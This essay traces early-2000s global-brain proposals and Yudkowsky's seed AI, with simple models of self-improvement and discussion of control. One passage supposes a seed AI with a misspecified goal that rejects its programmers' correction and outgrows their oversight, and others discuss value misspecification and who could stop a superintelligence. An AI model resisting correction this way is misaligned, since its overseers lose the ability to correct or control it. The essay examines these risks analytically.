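Goertzel thought that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who advocated a seed AI, wanted the program to modify itself from the start in order to become intelligent. Goertzel was not certain that this was wrong, but after much thought he had found no good way to do it. He argued that a small program that modifies itself is easy to write but isn't intelligent. An intelligent program that runs on real computers, he said, needs many specialized parts, which make it large and hard to improve.

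The difficulty of schema learning was also Goertzel's main reason for expecting a program to take "years rather than hours" to reach superhuman intelligence. To a program like Webmind, its own code is one enormous schema, and schema learning was already the task that used the most computing power. The program would also need a usable view of its own code and a knowledge of computer science. It could not easily get this knowledge from research papers, which are less formal than they look. Goertzel wanted people to write it out in Mizar, a formal language for mathematics, but he didn't have the staff. The lack of knowledge would mostly delay the start of self-improvement, while the difficulty of schema learning would also slow it down afterwards.

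He argued that growth would be exponential, because each improvement would make the program better at improving itself. He gave no equation, but the simplest one that fits his description makes the rate of improvement proportional to the intelligence $I$ already reached:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = kI, \qquad I(t) = I_0 e^{kt}$$

Intelligence then doubles every $0.69/k$ units of time. If $k$ is 0.69 per year, it doubles every year, and if $k$ is 0.69 per hour, every hour. The argument for exponential growth is the same in both cases, so it cannot show whether the process will take years or hours. Goertzel said he did not know the rate and called his estimate of a few years an intuition.

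Nor does it follow that growth must be exponential. Suppose that improvements get harder to find as the program gets better, so that the rate depends only on the square root of $I$:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = k\sqrt{I}, \qquad I(t) = \left(\sqrt{I_0} + \frac{kt}{2}\right)^2$$

Each improvement still speeds up the next, as Goertzel said, but intelligence now grows only with the square of time. Which equation is more accurate depends on how quickly the easy improvements run out, and nobody could measure that without a program that improved itself.

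### A friendly review and an unfinished system

Carl Henning Reschke of the University of Witten/Herdecke reviewed the book in 2005 for a journal on social simulation, in an article also titled *Creating Internet Intelligence*. He called Goertzel an "exceptional thinker" and found the text easy to read, though some parts seemed "stuck together". He particularly liked the book's account of emergence, which he considered much better than his own attempt in the same journal, even if it did not clearly distinguish two types of emergence.

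Reschke's main objection was that Goertzel often alluded to evolution but never discussed it properly. The plan would let programs combine their abilities and even merge their "brains", and Reschke wanted to know what would happen when they did. The agent simulation shows why he was right to ask, since evolution there produced behaviour that the designers had neither wanted nor expected. Reschke did not discuss whether Webmind worked, noting only that the project had closed and that people were still exploring the issues it had raised.

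Goertzel had answered several practical objections in 2001. Some critics thought that text and numbers were too poor an environment for a mind to grow in, which he dismissed as "plain old anthropomorphism". He took two other objections more seriously. One was that Webmind had so many adjustable settings that it might take forever to get it working, which he called "a bit of a worry". He replied that settings chosen for one module alone had so far been at least acceptable when the modules ran together. The other was that computers were still too weak, and Goertzel admitted that this scared him a little. He was relying on Webworld for schema learning and on a single supercomputer for conversation.

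The team's experience supported both worries. The program was too slow to test the settings automatically, and so complicated that the programmers had to adjust them while they were still looking for bugs. The final version before the company closed was probably also too slow and memory-intensive to run all the code written for its central thinking processes. Many of those processes had never run in realistic situations or in interesting combinations. In the two months after the closure, the remaining researchers began to redesign the core.

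Before the company closed, Goertzel reported that Webmind did very well in early tests on financial prediction, but his description of the program gives no figures. Success at that task would have shown only that Webmind worked as a specialized tool. Baby Webmind, which was to hold its first moderately intelligent conversations in 2002, never appeared, and neither did the later version that was meant to understand its own code. According to Goertzel, intelligence lay mostly in the interaction of the parts, and the team had never been able to run all of them together.

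## The Brussels workshop of July 2001

Heylighen organized the First Global Brain Workshop at the Free University of Brussels from 3 to 5 July 2001. Four months after Webmind Inc. failed, Goertzel presented the company's program there as the cortex of a global brain. He later recalled, in an interview with Heylighen on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), that the workshop was partly his own suggestion.

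The Global Brain Group's announcement, *From Intelligent Networks to the Global Brain* (2001), limited attendance to 30 people so that discussion could be intensive. The organizers wanted the participants to agree on a general definition of the global brain and to start preparing a much larger conference in Silicon Valley for the following summer. The list of questions for discussion begins with "What is the global brain?", and the speakers gave incompatible answers.

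### Neither global nor a brain

Luis Rocha, a member of the organizing committee who studied complex systems at Los Alamos, took part through the webcast. His talk had the most openly dissenting title, which he lists on his page *The Global Brain and Adaptive Webs* as "The Global Brain is neither Global Nor a Brain".

Rocha's workshop paper, *Adaptive Webs for Heterarchies with Diverse Communities of Users* (2001), is less blunt. It discusses organizations whose members answer to one another rather than to a boss. Rocha expected such networks to develop higher levels of control anyway. His example was Hungary after socialism, where firms formed alliances whose strategies were visible only at the level of the whole business network. But he added that one organization can belong to several systems of control at once. This suggests many overlapping systems, and gives no particular reason to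 expect a single worldwide one.

In *Simulating a Global Brain*, Judge, McLaren and colleagues (2001) noted that "global" can mean worldwide, unitary (like the Earth in a photograph from space) or integrated into a coherent whole. They worked with the Union of International Associations, which Paul Otlet had helped to found, and maintained linked databases of about 56,000 world problems and 32,000 strategies for dealing with them. They suggested that the problems might be the brain's neuroses. The databases were worldwide, but the team found integration much harder, because people hold strong and conflicting views while coalitions need a simple picture to act on.

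Joslyn set a stricter condition. In the abstract that the Global Brain Group published, he describes communities of people and programs that use networked information, and physical systems that they control through the network. He thought a network needed both the communities and the physical systems to come close to being a global brain. By this standard, a Web that only answered questions would not qualify.

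Even within Webmind Inc., people disagreed. Stephan Bugaj, Goertzel's colleague and co-author, thought the global brain would begin with "augmented humans" rather than smart machines. He expected better interfaces, faster networks and better data retrieval to come first and later make AI systems easier to train. He thought those systems would remain inferior to people at some tasks for a long time.

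### Edmonds: one internet cannot evolve

Bruce Edmonds, of the Centre for Policy Modelling in Manchester, argued that the internet as a whole could never become a brain, however sophisticated its interactions. In his view, adaptive behaviour evolves only in units that reproduce, vary, and do better or worse in their environment. Animals meet these conditions, and those with brains presumably left more descendants. Ideas do too, because people copy, change and drop them. The internet as a whole does not, because there is only one and it does not reproduce.

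The outcome also depends on whether individuals or whole communities evolve. When individuals evolve separately, each can improve its own position while the community's performance drops slightly. When whole communities compete and reproduce, the communities improve, partly at their members' expense. Edmonds concluded that being part of a brain is a different experience from being part of a community.

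Heylighen and Campbell had already argued that humanity has no rivals whose competition could make it cooperate. Edmonds's argument is broader because it also covers programs. It is consistent with a simulation that Goertzel and his colleagues presented at the same workshop, in which agents evolved as individuals and did not use the intelligent options available to them.

Edmonds thought that parts of the internet might evolve brains. They would have to become distinct units that could copy themselves reliably, and users' needs for information would probably determine which survived. The units would also have to become quite complex before the benefits of a brain outweighed the resources it used. He expected attempts to design intelligence into the whole network to fail, and predicted that "what you will get is a computer".

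That last claim does not follow from the others. Natural selection explains how a brain can arise without a designer, but this does not show that people cannot design one. Edmonds said only that designers would "probably" fail.

His premise is also too strong, because a system can adapt without a population of copies. He cited the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman, who held that a kind of selection among groups of nerve cells shapes behaviour. According to *The Neuronal Replicator Hypothesis*, Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, ridiculed this theory as "Neural Edelmanism" because he could find nothing in it that multiplied and passed on its variations. Yet Edelman's groups of cells can adapt, and so can programs that keep any small change that raises their score, or that learn from rewards.

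They do need a score or a reward, and on this point Edmonds's objection still holds. A rat's brain rewards it for finding food because rats without such a reward left fewer descendants. In Heylighen and Bollen's network of nouns, users' clicks served as the reward for single links. Nothing comparable rewards the internet as a whole when humanity does better, or identifies which parts of it were responsible.

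Biologists still discuss this problem. In *The Collective Intelligence of Evolution and Development*, Watson and Levin (2023) write that, "at first glance", evolution and learning reward an individual as a whole, whereas a collective consists of many separately evolving units, which makes it hard to assign credit. *Design for an Individual*, a theoretical paper, uses models of learning in neural networks to explore how selection on the parts could organize them into a new unit. If selection can do this, a whole might become a unit without first having rivals, but this is a hypothesis.

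### Heylighen: a society with less friction needs a nervous system

Heylighen's talk had the title "Why the Global Superorganism Must Evolve a Brain". He began with the division of labour. People and organizations that specialize and trade are more efficient than those that do everything themselves, so specialization and exchange keep spreading. Goods, energy and information then move with less and less "friction", which makes people richer and freer but also creates three dangers:

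- People receive more messages and options than they can attend to.
- A disturbance in one place affects many others, including distant ones.
- A small change can feed on itself and quickly grow into a catastrophe, such as a financial collapse or an epidemic.

He concluded that society needs control at the global level, as an animal needs a central nervous system. The global brain would filter information for individuals, monitor how events affect one another and help people agree on common values. He thought most of it was already forming from the bottom up as channels for communication and trade improved. For the hardest problems he also wanted top-down agreements, such as the Kyoto protocol on greenhouse gases, the World Trade Organization and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

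This argument has a gap, as Edmonds's objection shows. A species that needs better eyesight may die out without evolving it. A global society that needs a brain may likewise fail to get one, because selection requires competing societies and there is only one.

Heylighen could reply that selection acts on the channels, since people abandon a slow service for a fast one. But faster channels also reduce friction, so the process that was supposed to build the brain adds to the dangers the brain was supposed to control. Nothing in the argument shows that control will grow faster than the dangers.

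The agreements avoid this difficulty because people negotiate them on purpose. But governments have to want them, and each gains if the others bear the cost. The United States had rejected the Kyoto protocol in March 2001, less than four months before the workshop. Heylighen gave people a good reason to want better global coordination, but his case for predicting that they would achieve it was weak.

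*The Global Superorganism* combined a stronger nervous system for society with more autonomy for individuals and a decline of hierarchies. That combination is possible if the system mostly informs and advises. But advice alone seems unlikely to stop a financial panic, because each person has a good reason to sell before everyone else does.

### Hibbard: why machines would become the largest nodes

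Edmonds and Heylighen argued from evolution, whereas Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin argued from the shape of the network. In *Network Diameter and Emotional Values in the Global Brain*, he defined a network's diameter as the average number of links on the shortest path between two nodes. If every node links to every other, the diameter is 1. If $N$ nodes are in a line and each links only to its neighbours, the diameter is $(N+1)/3$.

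Irregular networks usually have much smaller diameters than the line. Suppose each node has $k$ links to others chosen at random. One step reaches about $k$ nodes, two steps reach about $k^2$, and $d$ steps reach about $k^d$. The diameter is roughly the number of steps at which this equals the whole network:

$$k^d \approx N, \qquad d \approx \frac{\log N}{\log k}, \qquad k \approx N^{1/d}$$

If $k$ stays the same while $N$ grows, the diameter grows too. Hibbard cited a study which found that larger mammal brains have more connections per nerve cell, keeping the diameter at about 2.6 from mice to whales. At that diameter, the formula gives about 7,000 connections per cell for a cortex of ten billion nerve cells.

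People cannot add connections in this way. Hibbard estimated that a person can follow one or two conversations at a time and know about 200 other people well. The table applies the formula to networks of people:

| People in the network | Links each person needs for a diameter of 2.6 | Diameter if each person has 200 links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 200 | 2.6 |
| 6 billion | about 5,800 | 4.2 |
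| 60 billion | about 14,000 | 4.7 |

A network in which people know one another well could therefore match a mammal's brain only up to about a million members. For the six billion people alive in 2001 to match it, each would need about 5,800 relationships, 29 times as many as Hibbard thought possible. People in real networks of acquaintances are more steps apart than the formula predicts, because a person's friends often know one another and so lead back to the same people. Hibbard used the popular figure of six steps between any two people.

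A machine that could talk with everybody would shorten these paths. Each person would be one link from the machine and two from anyone else, so the diameter would fall to about 2. The machine would have six billion links, but each person would need only one more. Hibbard saw Google as an early example, since a search engine shortens the path between Web pages by linking to a large share of them. He concluded that machines "must ultimately be the largest nodes" of a global brain.

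The calculation is sound, but it proves less than he claimed. Nerve cells need a short path because feedback has to reach them while the stimulus is still present, but people can remember what they did and learn from feedback that arrives days later. Hibbard recognized this difference and replied that human memory is finite, so a network that grew without limit would eventually need something larger. But the human population is not growing without limit, and the table shows that one ten times as large would add only about half a step.

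Like de Rosnay's giant cluster, a short path does not make a network intelligent. The network's intelligence depends on what the machine at the centre does with its links, which the diameter does not measure.

Other speakers proposed ways to overcome the same human limits without a central machine. Shann Turnbull, who studied corporate governance in Sydney, estimated that a person can trust about 150 others. He proposed organizing people in small units within larger ones, as the cooperatives around the Spanish town of Mondragon do, so that each unit handled most of its own information. Pór (2001), in *Designing for the Emergence of a Global-scale Collective Intelligence*, likewise wanted learning communities rather than individuals to be the main nodes. In *Complexity and Information Overload*, Heylighen agreed that society needed systems with greater capacities than any human, but insisted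 that people be essential components of them.

### Who would decide what the largest machines want?

Hibbard thought that a global brain made only of people would resemble a liberal democracy, in which many individuals influence the common values and pursue their own interests. Very large machines would change this, because they would influence the common values more than any person. He also expected one machine to dominate, because a service becomes more valuable as more people use it and because he suspected most people would want a close relationship with only one machine.

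He found such power frightening but also saw it as an opportunity. Evolution had made human beings selfish, but engineers could design a machine to promote human happiness and give it no interests of its own. Companies and governments would be tempted to build selfish machines instead, so he wanted the Global Brain Group to educate the public about the danger.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the advocate of a seed AI, attacked Hibbard's goal of happiness in a 2008 book chapter on AI and global risk. He quoted the article that Hibbard's workshop paper cites for this proposal, in which Hibbard suggested training simple machines to recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language, and then building what they learned into more powerful machines as their values. Yudkowsky objected that the machine might learn to value something that only resembled happiness in the training examples. If it learned from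 pictures of smiling people, tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces might meet its goal, and a superintelligent machine might fill the galaxy with them.

Hibbard answered that a superintelligent machine would recognize human expressions better than people do and would not be fooled by such pictures. This reply confuses what the machine knows with what it wants. The machine could know that a picture is not a happy person and still prefer the picture, if its values came from the earlier, cruder training. Goertzel's reward button for Webmind has a similar weakness. Even a machine that measured happiness correctly might decide to drug everyone, so its designers would have to specify much more than happiness.

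Vladimir Mokiy, of the Informological Institute in Moscow, gave the only talk with "safety" in its title. He warned that a global brain would produce illusions if people gave it problems beyond its real abilities. He derived this from the "potency" of planetary space, but did not explain how to measure it. His clearest point was that humanity had no "Global Ethics for the Global Brain", meaning a shared worldview with agreed principles. This is a problem for Hibbard too, because people who disagree about what a good life is will also disagree about what a machine should count as happiness.

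### Kaplan's eleven days on the stock market

Hibbard predicted that a machine that knew everyone would be a "nearly infallible stock market investor", until such machines made the stock market disappear. Craig Kaplan, head of a small Californian firm called iQ Company, had already tried something similar with 63 people. Much of the workshop was theoretical, but *Forecasting Stock Prices Using Collective Intelligence* (Kaplan, 2001) reported a test with a measurable result.

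Kaplan recruited members of Save Our Shores, a local environmental group, and promised a donation of at least one cent for every forecast. Participants visited a website and predicted the next day's closing price of any stocks they chose. The program combined the predictions for each stock, giving more weight to people who had predicted that stock accurately before. If the combined forecast was above the current price, the program simulated buying the stock just before the market closed, and if it was below, the program simulated selling.

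The test ran from 5 to 20 February 2001, which included eleven trading days. The system gained 0.11%, while the three main American stock indices all fell:

| | Result over the test period | Kaplan's margin over it, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's system | +0.11% | |
| Dow Jones | −2.14% | 2.25 |
| S&P 500 | −5.57% | 5.68 |
| NASDAQ | −12.29% | 12.40 |

The margins look impressive mainly because the market fell. An investor who held cash would have beaten the NASDAQ by 12.29 points, so the system itself contributed the remaining 0.11. Even this comparison is flawed, because the 0.11% is the average result of a one-day trade, while the index figures measure the loss from holding shares for the whole period.

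Kaplan's better argument for collective intelligence was that gains rose with the number of people behind a forecast. Trades based on one or two people's forecasts gained 0.02% on average, those based on three people's gained 1.73%, and those based on four or more people's gained 3.23%. But 368 of the 401 combined forecasts came from only one or two people, and just 16 came from four or more. Stocks also tend to rise and fall together, so 16 forecasts made within eleven days may amount to far fewer independent tests.

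The three averages also imply an overall gain of about 0.22%, twice the figure Kaplan reported. He did not explain the difference, which may come from his rule of trading larger amounts when he expected larger price changes.

Kaplan defined collective intelligence as a group making better decisions than its individual members. He compared the participants' combined forecasts with stock indices, assuming that the indices reflected the decisions of individual investors. Comparing the combined forecasts with each participant's own would have tested his definition directly. He acknowledged that he needed a longer test with more people.

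His later company, PredictWallStreet, ran one. Between May 2007 and July 2013 it published 12,235 forecasts for stocks priced above five dollars, each before the market opened. It calculated that an investor who followed them would have earned 11.7% a year, against 4.3% from the S&P 500 (PredictWallStreet 2013). This is much better evidence, because the company published the forecasts in advance and the period included a financial crisis. But the trades were still hypothetical, and the calculation left out commissions and the effect of the trades on prices. An annual return of 11.7% is about 0.044% per trading day, so daily trading costs of 0.05% of the money invested would have wiped out the whole profit.

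## Seed AI, the designed alternative

Kaplan's program could only combine what its participants already believed about the market. A rival proposal from the same years needed people only at the start, to write a modest program that could improve its own design. The program would then reach superhuman intelligence without further human help.

The leading advocate was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American who was 18 when he announced *Coding a Transhuman AI* on a mailing list in September 1998. Yudkowsky (1998) called the work about halfway complete. Its alternative titles included "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps", which borrowed the word "Power" from a Vinge novel, where it means a superhuman mind. In a second version, released in May 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) declared that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived". That year he also helped found the Singularity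 Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which aimed to build such a program.

### How the seed was supposed to grow

In November 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that he had invented the term "seed AI", which he defined as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its architecture. The AI would redesign itself to be more intelligent, then use the new intelligence to redesign itself again, until it either reached the limits of its hardware or became intelligent enough to create "rapid infrastructure". By this he meant nanotechnology, the construction of materials and machines molecule by molecule. Presumably the AI could then build itself better hardware and continue improving.

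In *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001), Yudkowsky's expanded account of the design, the first program did not have to be very intelligent as long as it could keep improving. Its code therefore had to be clear enough for the program itself to understand.

Yudkowsky did not expect this program to form by itself. *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, August 2001) gave the first two milestones. In the first, the parts would work separately. In the second, they would work together to produce a single "choreographed" thought, meaning that the programmers would have worked out in advance exactly how the machinery would produce it, with nothing spontaneous or emergent about it.

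Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, described the machinery as five levels, each built on the one before:

- code
- sensory modalities, which find structure in raw data, as human vision finds edges in an image
- concepts
- thoughts
- deliberation, in which a series of thoughts solves a problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that an AI could have a sensory modality for program code, a sense that human programmers lack. He made the suggestion in a paper for a book that Goertzel co-edited. Their theories had much in common, and both treated a mind as a system of specialized parts that depend on one another.

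Goertzel had believed that Yudkowsky wanted a program to become intelligent by modifying itself from the start. The milestones suggest otherwise, since they put a working thought before any rewriting. In February 2002 Yudkowsky also guessed that general intelligence would take 80% of the effort of building a seed AI, self-improvement 10%, and making it friendly to people 10%. On these figures, the two men agreed that most of the work came before self-improvement. They disagreed more about where the mind belonged, since Goertzel wanted his to become part of a global brain.

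### Why one small team might be enough

Webmind Inc. had employed 50 scientists and engineers without finishing its program. Yudkowsky thought a seed AI might take fewer resources. *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) set out a broad strategy for reaching the Singularity, but he later added a note that a better understanding of seed AI might make it possible to build one with fewer resources than he had thought. He kept the original strategy as a fallback. According to a reader's summary of *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom later went further, holding that one person could in principle write a seed AI on an ordinary personal computer, though he thought this unlikely to happen soon.

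A few people might be enough because the program would soon do most of the work. Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), expressed the speed of the process as a ratio:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it. At first the programmers supply nearly all the effort. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point at which the program begins to supply most of it.

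An example with invented numbers shows what a small team would have to achieve. Let $I$ be the number of programmers whose work on the design the program could do itself, and suppose that it starts at zero with a team of ten. If recalcitrance stays at a constant $R$, then

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{10 + I}{R}, \qquad I(t) = 10\left(e^{t/R} - 1\right)$$

With $R$ at 1.44 years, the combined effort of team and program doubles every year. The table compares this case with one in which the team leaves after the first year and one in which the team stays but recalcitrance doubles at the end of every year.

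| Years | Program's ability, team stays | Team leaves after year 1 | Team stays, recalcitrance doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 | 20 | 18 |
| 3 | 70 | 40 | 24 |
| 5 | 310 | 160 | 28 |
| 10 | 10,230 | 5,120 | 30 |

The crossover comes after one year. If the team then leaves, the program still reaches half the level it would have reached with them. But if improvements keep getting harder to find, it never does the work of more than 30 programmers. The argument for a small team depends on improvements staying easy to find. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), more than a decade after his first designs, Yudkowsky still called the returns on investing intelligence in more intelligence the key issue, and noted that there had been very little attempt to treat it formally.

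The example also leaves out everyone outside the team of ten. A thousand people working together on another system with the same recalcitrance would reach any high level of ability about six and a half years before the team. The economist Robin Hanson raised a similar doubt in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky over whether one project could outpace the rest of the world, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson thought it very unlikely that a company's tools could improve one another so quickly that the company overtook the whole economy. He pointed to Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose laboratory built tools in the 1960s partly to help it build better tools. The tools spread widely, and Engelbart's team never pulled ahead.

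Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's improvements were not recursive enough. A mouse makes a person slightly quicker at designing the next mouse, but the designer's brain stays the same. The same objection applies to intelligence amplification, and so to Heylighen and Bollen's learning Web, which would have helped people find pages without making them better at thinking. The argument explains why Engelbart's laboratory did not take off, but it does not show that a program able to change its own "brain" would find enough improvements to take off.

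Hanson's side also has a difficulty, because a thousand people do not automatically work together, for the reasons Heylighen and Campbell gave, while a single program has no rival members to coordinate. Neither side knew how to weigh the far larger number of people behind the global brain against the seed AI's far fewer conflicts of interest.

### Why the goals had to come first

In his message of November 1999, Yudkowsky wrote that he was certainly not worrying about a seed AI becoming "a nemesis of humanity". By June 2001 he had written *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a long technical document about how to keep one from doing harm. It set out the design features that would make an AI benevolent, or "Friendly", and analysed how an AI's psychology would differ from a person's.

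Yudkowsky did not expect an AI to be greedy or resentful by default. Like Hibbard, he thought that people's selfish motives came from evolution and that a programmer would have to give an AI any motives it had. In a 2001 mailing list discussion of seed AI proposals, he referred other members to the sections he had written on selfishness and on anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits to nonhuman things.

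A program without selfish motives can still have the wrong goal. Suppose programmers want a seed AI to cure patients, but its goal as written is to raise the number of patients a hospital discharges. Before rewriting any part of itself, the AI predicts whether the new version would better serve its present goal. Replacing "discharged" with "cured" would lower the number of discharges, so the AI would reject the correction. It would accept every change that made it better at discharging patients. An ordinary program with this fault would keep making the same mistake, but a seed AI would also become more capable at each step, until the programmers could neither understand its design nor overrule it.

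Yudkowsky's remedy was to have the AI treat its written goals as an imperfect description of what the programmers meant. A correction would then be new information about the real goal, and the AI would have a reason to accept it. This is better than trying to write a perfect list of goals, but the programmers would still have to define correctly, before the AI grew, what counts as evidence of what they meant. An AI that took their spoken approval as evidence would have the same weakness as Webmind with its reward button.

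Yudkowsky guessed that Friendliness would take 10% of the effort, which was low for a component that could spoil everything else. But he was early in treating it as part of the design. Bostrom still asks, in the abstract of his book, whether anyone can build a seed AI in a way that lets humanity survive the result.

### Does "emergence" explain anything?

Yudkowsky published his best-known criticism of reasoning about emergence, *The Futility of Emergence*, several years later, in 2007. He did not discuss the global brain there, but he criticized the habit of calling intelligence an "emergent phenomenon" as if that explained it. He argued that the description, taken literally, fits everything larger than a quark and so rules nothing out. Learning that intelligence is emergent does not help anyone make new predictions about how a mind behaves.

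He objected to the noun "emergence" but accepted the phrase "emerges from" when a specific model follows it. Chemistry, for example, emerges from the interactions of atoms, and physicists can specify those interactions and calculate their results. He suggested deleting "emergent" from a sentence to see whether it loses any meaning.

Other writers on the same forum thought Yudkowsky had gone too far. *Reply to The Futility of Emergence* argues that the word "emergence" is informative because it indicates that a property depends on how the parts interact. *Is Emergence Magic?*, a reply from 2025, criticizes him for attacking confused users of the idea and ignoring its leading proponents. It recalls that a commenter offered superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some cold materials, as a perfect example of an emergent phenomenon. Yudkowsky agreed and added that non-superconductivity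 was also emergent.

His answer is funny and mostly right, since the electrons in an ordinary wire also produce its resistance by interacting. But the word can still help someone choose what to study. If a network's abilities depend on interaction between its computers, an engineer who tests each computer separately will miss them.

Removing the word "emerge" from the ten-billion argument leaves only a number and the hope that intelligence will result, so the objection applies to Russell as well as to Mayer-Kress and Barczys. It applies less to de Rosnay's buttons and threads, which are a specific model, though of connection rather than thinking.

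Part of Heylighen and Bollen's 1996 plan passes the exercise. Their three rules for strengthening links show how a link from "father" to "mother" could emerge from browsing, and anyone could run the rules to see whether it did. The same is true of spreading activation. But their last stage, in which the Web discovers new concepts and rules, had no comparable model. Heylighen had himself complained about proposals without mechanisms, so he and Yudkowsky agreed on this point.

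Goertzel's 2001 plan had many mechanisms, but nobody had seen them produce intelligence together. *Coding a Transhuman AI* and its successors had the same weakness. Yudkowsky described five levels of organization and how each would support the next, but by 2002 he had no program that could produce even one choreographed thought. His test can separate explanations from empty words, but it can't show which of two detailed, untested explanations is correct.

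### Bostrom's version of an internet that wakes up

Bostrom treated networks as one of several possible paths to superintelligence, alongside AI, copying a brain into software, biological enhancement, and linking brains to computers. *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to his book, lists what he thought would make a network of people more capable: better communication, well-aligned incentives, fewer bureaucratic failures, and better ways of pooling information. Most of these are changes to institutions, which would address conflicts of interest between people more directly than better hyperlinks could.

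In a passage that organism.earth reproduces, he points out that a society with greater collective intelligence need not be better off, or even wiser. For example, a network could become very good at predicting what people will buy without getting any better at preventing wars.

Bostrom then took up the idea, familiar from Vinge, that the internet might "wake up". He agreed it was implausible that machine intelligence, which engineers had worked hard on for decades, would appear on a network by accident. In the version he thought more plausible, many people would spend years improving search, data formats, software agents and the protocols agents use with each other, until these improvements formed the basis for a more unified intelligence. Such a system might have all the resources for explosive growth "save for one crucial ingredient", and become superintelligent once somebody supplied it.

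This closely resembles Heylighen and Bollen's learning Web with its searching agents, and Goertzel's plan for AI programs that shared a language. The objection about accidents therefore fails against both plans, though it is a good objection to the belief that connection alone would be enough.

Bostrom did not say what the crucial ingredient was, so his account of the final step explains no more than the word "emergence" does. He noted that this scenario converges with the path through AI, and a seed AI is an obvious candidate for the ingredient. It would have computers, data and software agents around the world ready for use. In June 1999, Yudkowsky told a correspondent that he could not work only on the design, because he also had to make sure there would be an internet capable of running it. On this view, the people who write the seed create the mind, which then runs on hardware supplied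 by the network.

### Can a brain in a vat become superintelligent?

Heylighen argues that the designers of self-improving AI misunderstand intelligence. *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (Heylighen, 2012) criticizes the philosopher David Chalmers, who had analysed the Singularity as the result of AI systems that design ever better AI systems. Heylighen adopts the "situated and embodied" view of cognition, which holds that minds develop through a constant, rich exchange between the senses, the body and the world. On this view, an AI that only rewrote itself would be like a brain in a vat, cut off from that exchange. He concludes that superhuman intelligence can emerge only in a distributed form, as a network of people, computers and other technologies.

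The objection has some force against the 1999 description of seed AI, in which the program goes from rewriting its code to nanotechnology. The equations that govern a new material are often too difficult to solve, so somebody has to run an experiment to learn how it behaves. However intelligent the program became, it might have to wait weeks for a laboratory result. Heylighen's view also gives a reason to expect recalcitrance to rise, because a program that had learned all it could from its own code would depend on slower sources.

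This objection is much weaker against the earlier part of the process. A program that works on programs can run a new version, time it and compare the results, all inside one computer. The computer is the part of the outside world that matters for this task, and the feedback is fast and exact. Mathematics is similar, because a machine can check a formal proof without a body. Yudkowsky also accounted for the senses, making sensory modalities the second of his five levels.

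Heylighen's standard also counts against his own earlier work. Visitors to the network of nouns chose from a list of ten words, so each choice carried about 3.3 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of ten). The 4,600 choices of the first run come to about 15,000 bits. Neuroscientists have estimated that the human eye sends the brain around ten million bits a second, so the eye would send that much in under two thousandths of a second. The whole Web would collect vastly more clicks, but each would still carry very little information compared with seeing and touching.

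Heylighen could answer that the people in the network do the seeing and touching, and that a click passes on a little of what they have learned. That is a reasonable defence of the global brain in the wider sense, which includes its users. But if a network can learn from human experience through something as limited as a click, a single program could learn from it too, by reading what people have written or talking to them. It could also use cameras and robots. Heylighen's premise is that a mind needs contact with the world, and an AI with an internet connection would have at least some. To conclude that only a network of people and machines could become superintelligent, he would also have to show that second-hand experience is enough for the network but not for the program.

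## Who could control a global brain, compared with a seed AI

Who could steer or stop a superhuman intelligence depends heavily on whether it arises in a network or in a single program. Heylighen gave his fullest answer in the FAQ on Principia Cybernetica Web, which he wrote and revised between August and November 2000. He devoted a group of questions to reasons for fearing the global brain and found most of the fears groundless. His arguments are mostly sensible individually, but some undermine others.

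### Could people simply leave?

Heylighen's first reassurance was that the global brain would disappear if people stopped using the network. Later in the same FAQ he says they would not stop, because individuals and groups that take part gain such an advantage that others have to imitate them or fall behind. He concludes that something like a global brain will evolve "whether we consciously want it or not".

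Both statements can be true, but if they are, the first offers little protection. Suppose the network has begun to harm everyone, and each country has to decide whether to stay on it. The invented numbers below show how well off a country is compared with a world in which every country has left.

| | The other countries stay | The other countries leave |
|---|---|---|
| A country that stays | −2 | +1 |
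| A country that leaves | −5 | 0 |

Whatever the others do, a country does better by staying. So every country stays and gets −2, although all would prefer 0. They are like the trees that Heylighen and Campbell described, which all grow taller but gain no light. Humanity could switch off the global brain only through a worldwide agreement that every country would be tempted to break.

Heylighen was willing to let individuals stay outside the global brain, as long as they did not endanger those inside. He compared them to hermits, or to the few people who refuse to own a telephone. In June he had suggested to *New Scientist* that people who wanted to belong but refused to share their knowledge might lose access. He also thought the benefits of belonging would be nearly irresistible. The greater those benefits are, the more serious the threat of disconnection becomes, which gives more power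 to whoever sets the terms of access.

He also did not expect unhappy users to have a competing global brain to move to. Two blocs of countries might build separate networks, as the capitalist and communist blocs had kept separate economies, but he thought that small differences in their rates of progress would compound until the slower bloc had to open up to the faster one.

### The market, and who would regulate it

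That is a problem for his comparison with a market, because consumers discipline a shop largely by going to another one. He also used the comparison to explain why the global brain would share humanity's goals.

Heylighen added that a global brain could serve each person's own goals as well as the majority's. It might make more early jazz available to one user and more baroque music to another. Both users can have what they want in this case, but his other example, pollution, is harder because people share the same air.

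When people disagree about something they must share, there may be no collective wish to follow. Imagine three equal groups choosing between closing coal-fired power stations, taxing them and waiting:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | close | tax | wait |
| Group 2 | tax | wait | close |
| Group 3 | wait | close | tax |

Two groups out of three prefer closing to taxing, two prefer taxing to waiting, and two prefer waiting to closing, so every option loses to another by two to one. The political theorist Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. A market settles the matter by counting money, which gives rich people more say, and a learning Web would do it by counting clicks, which gives more say to people who click a lot. In both cases, somebody has chosen the method of counting, and that choice affects the result.

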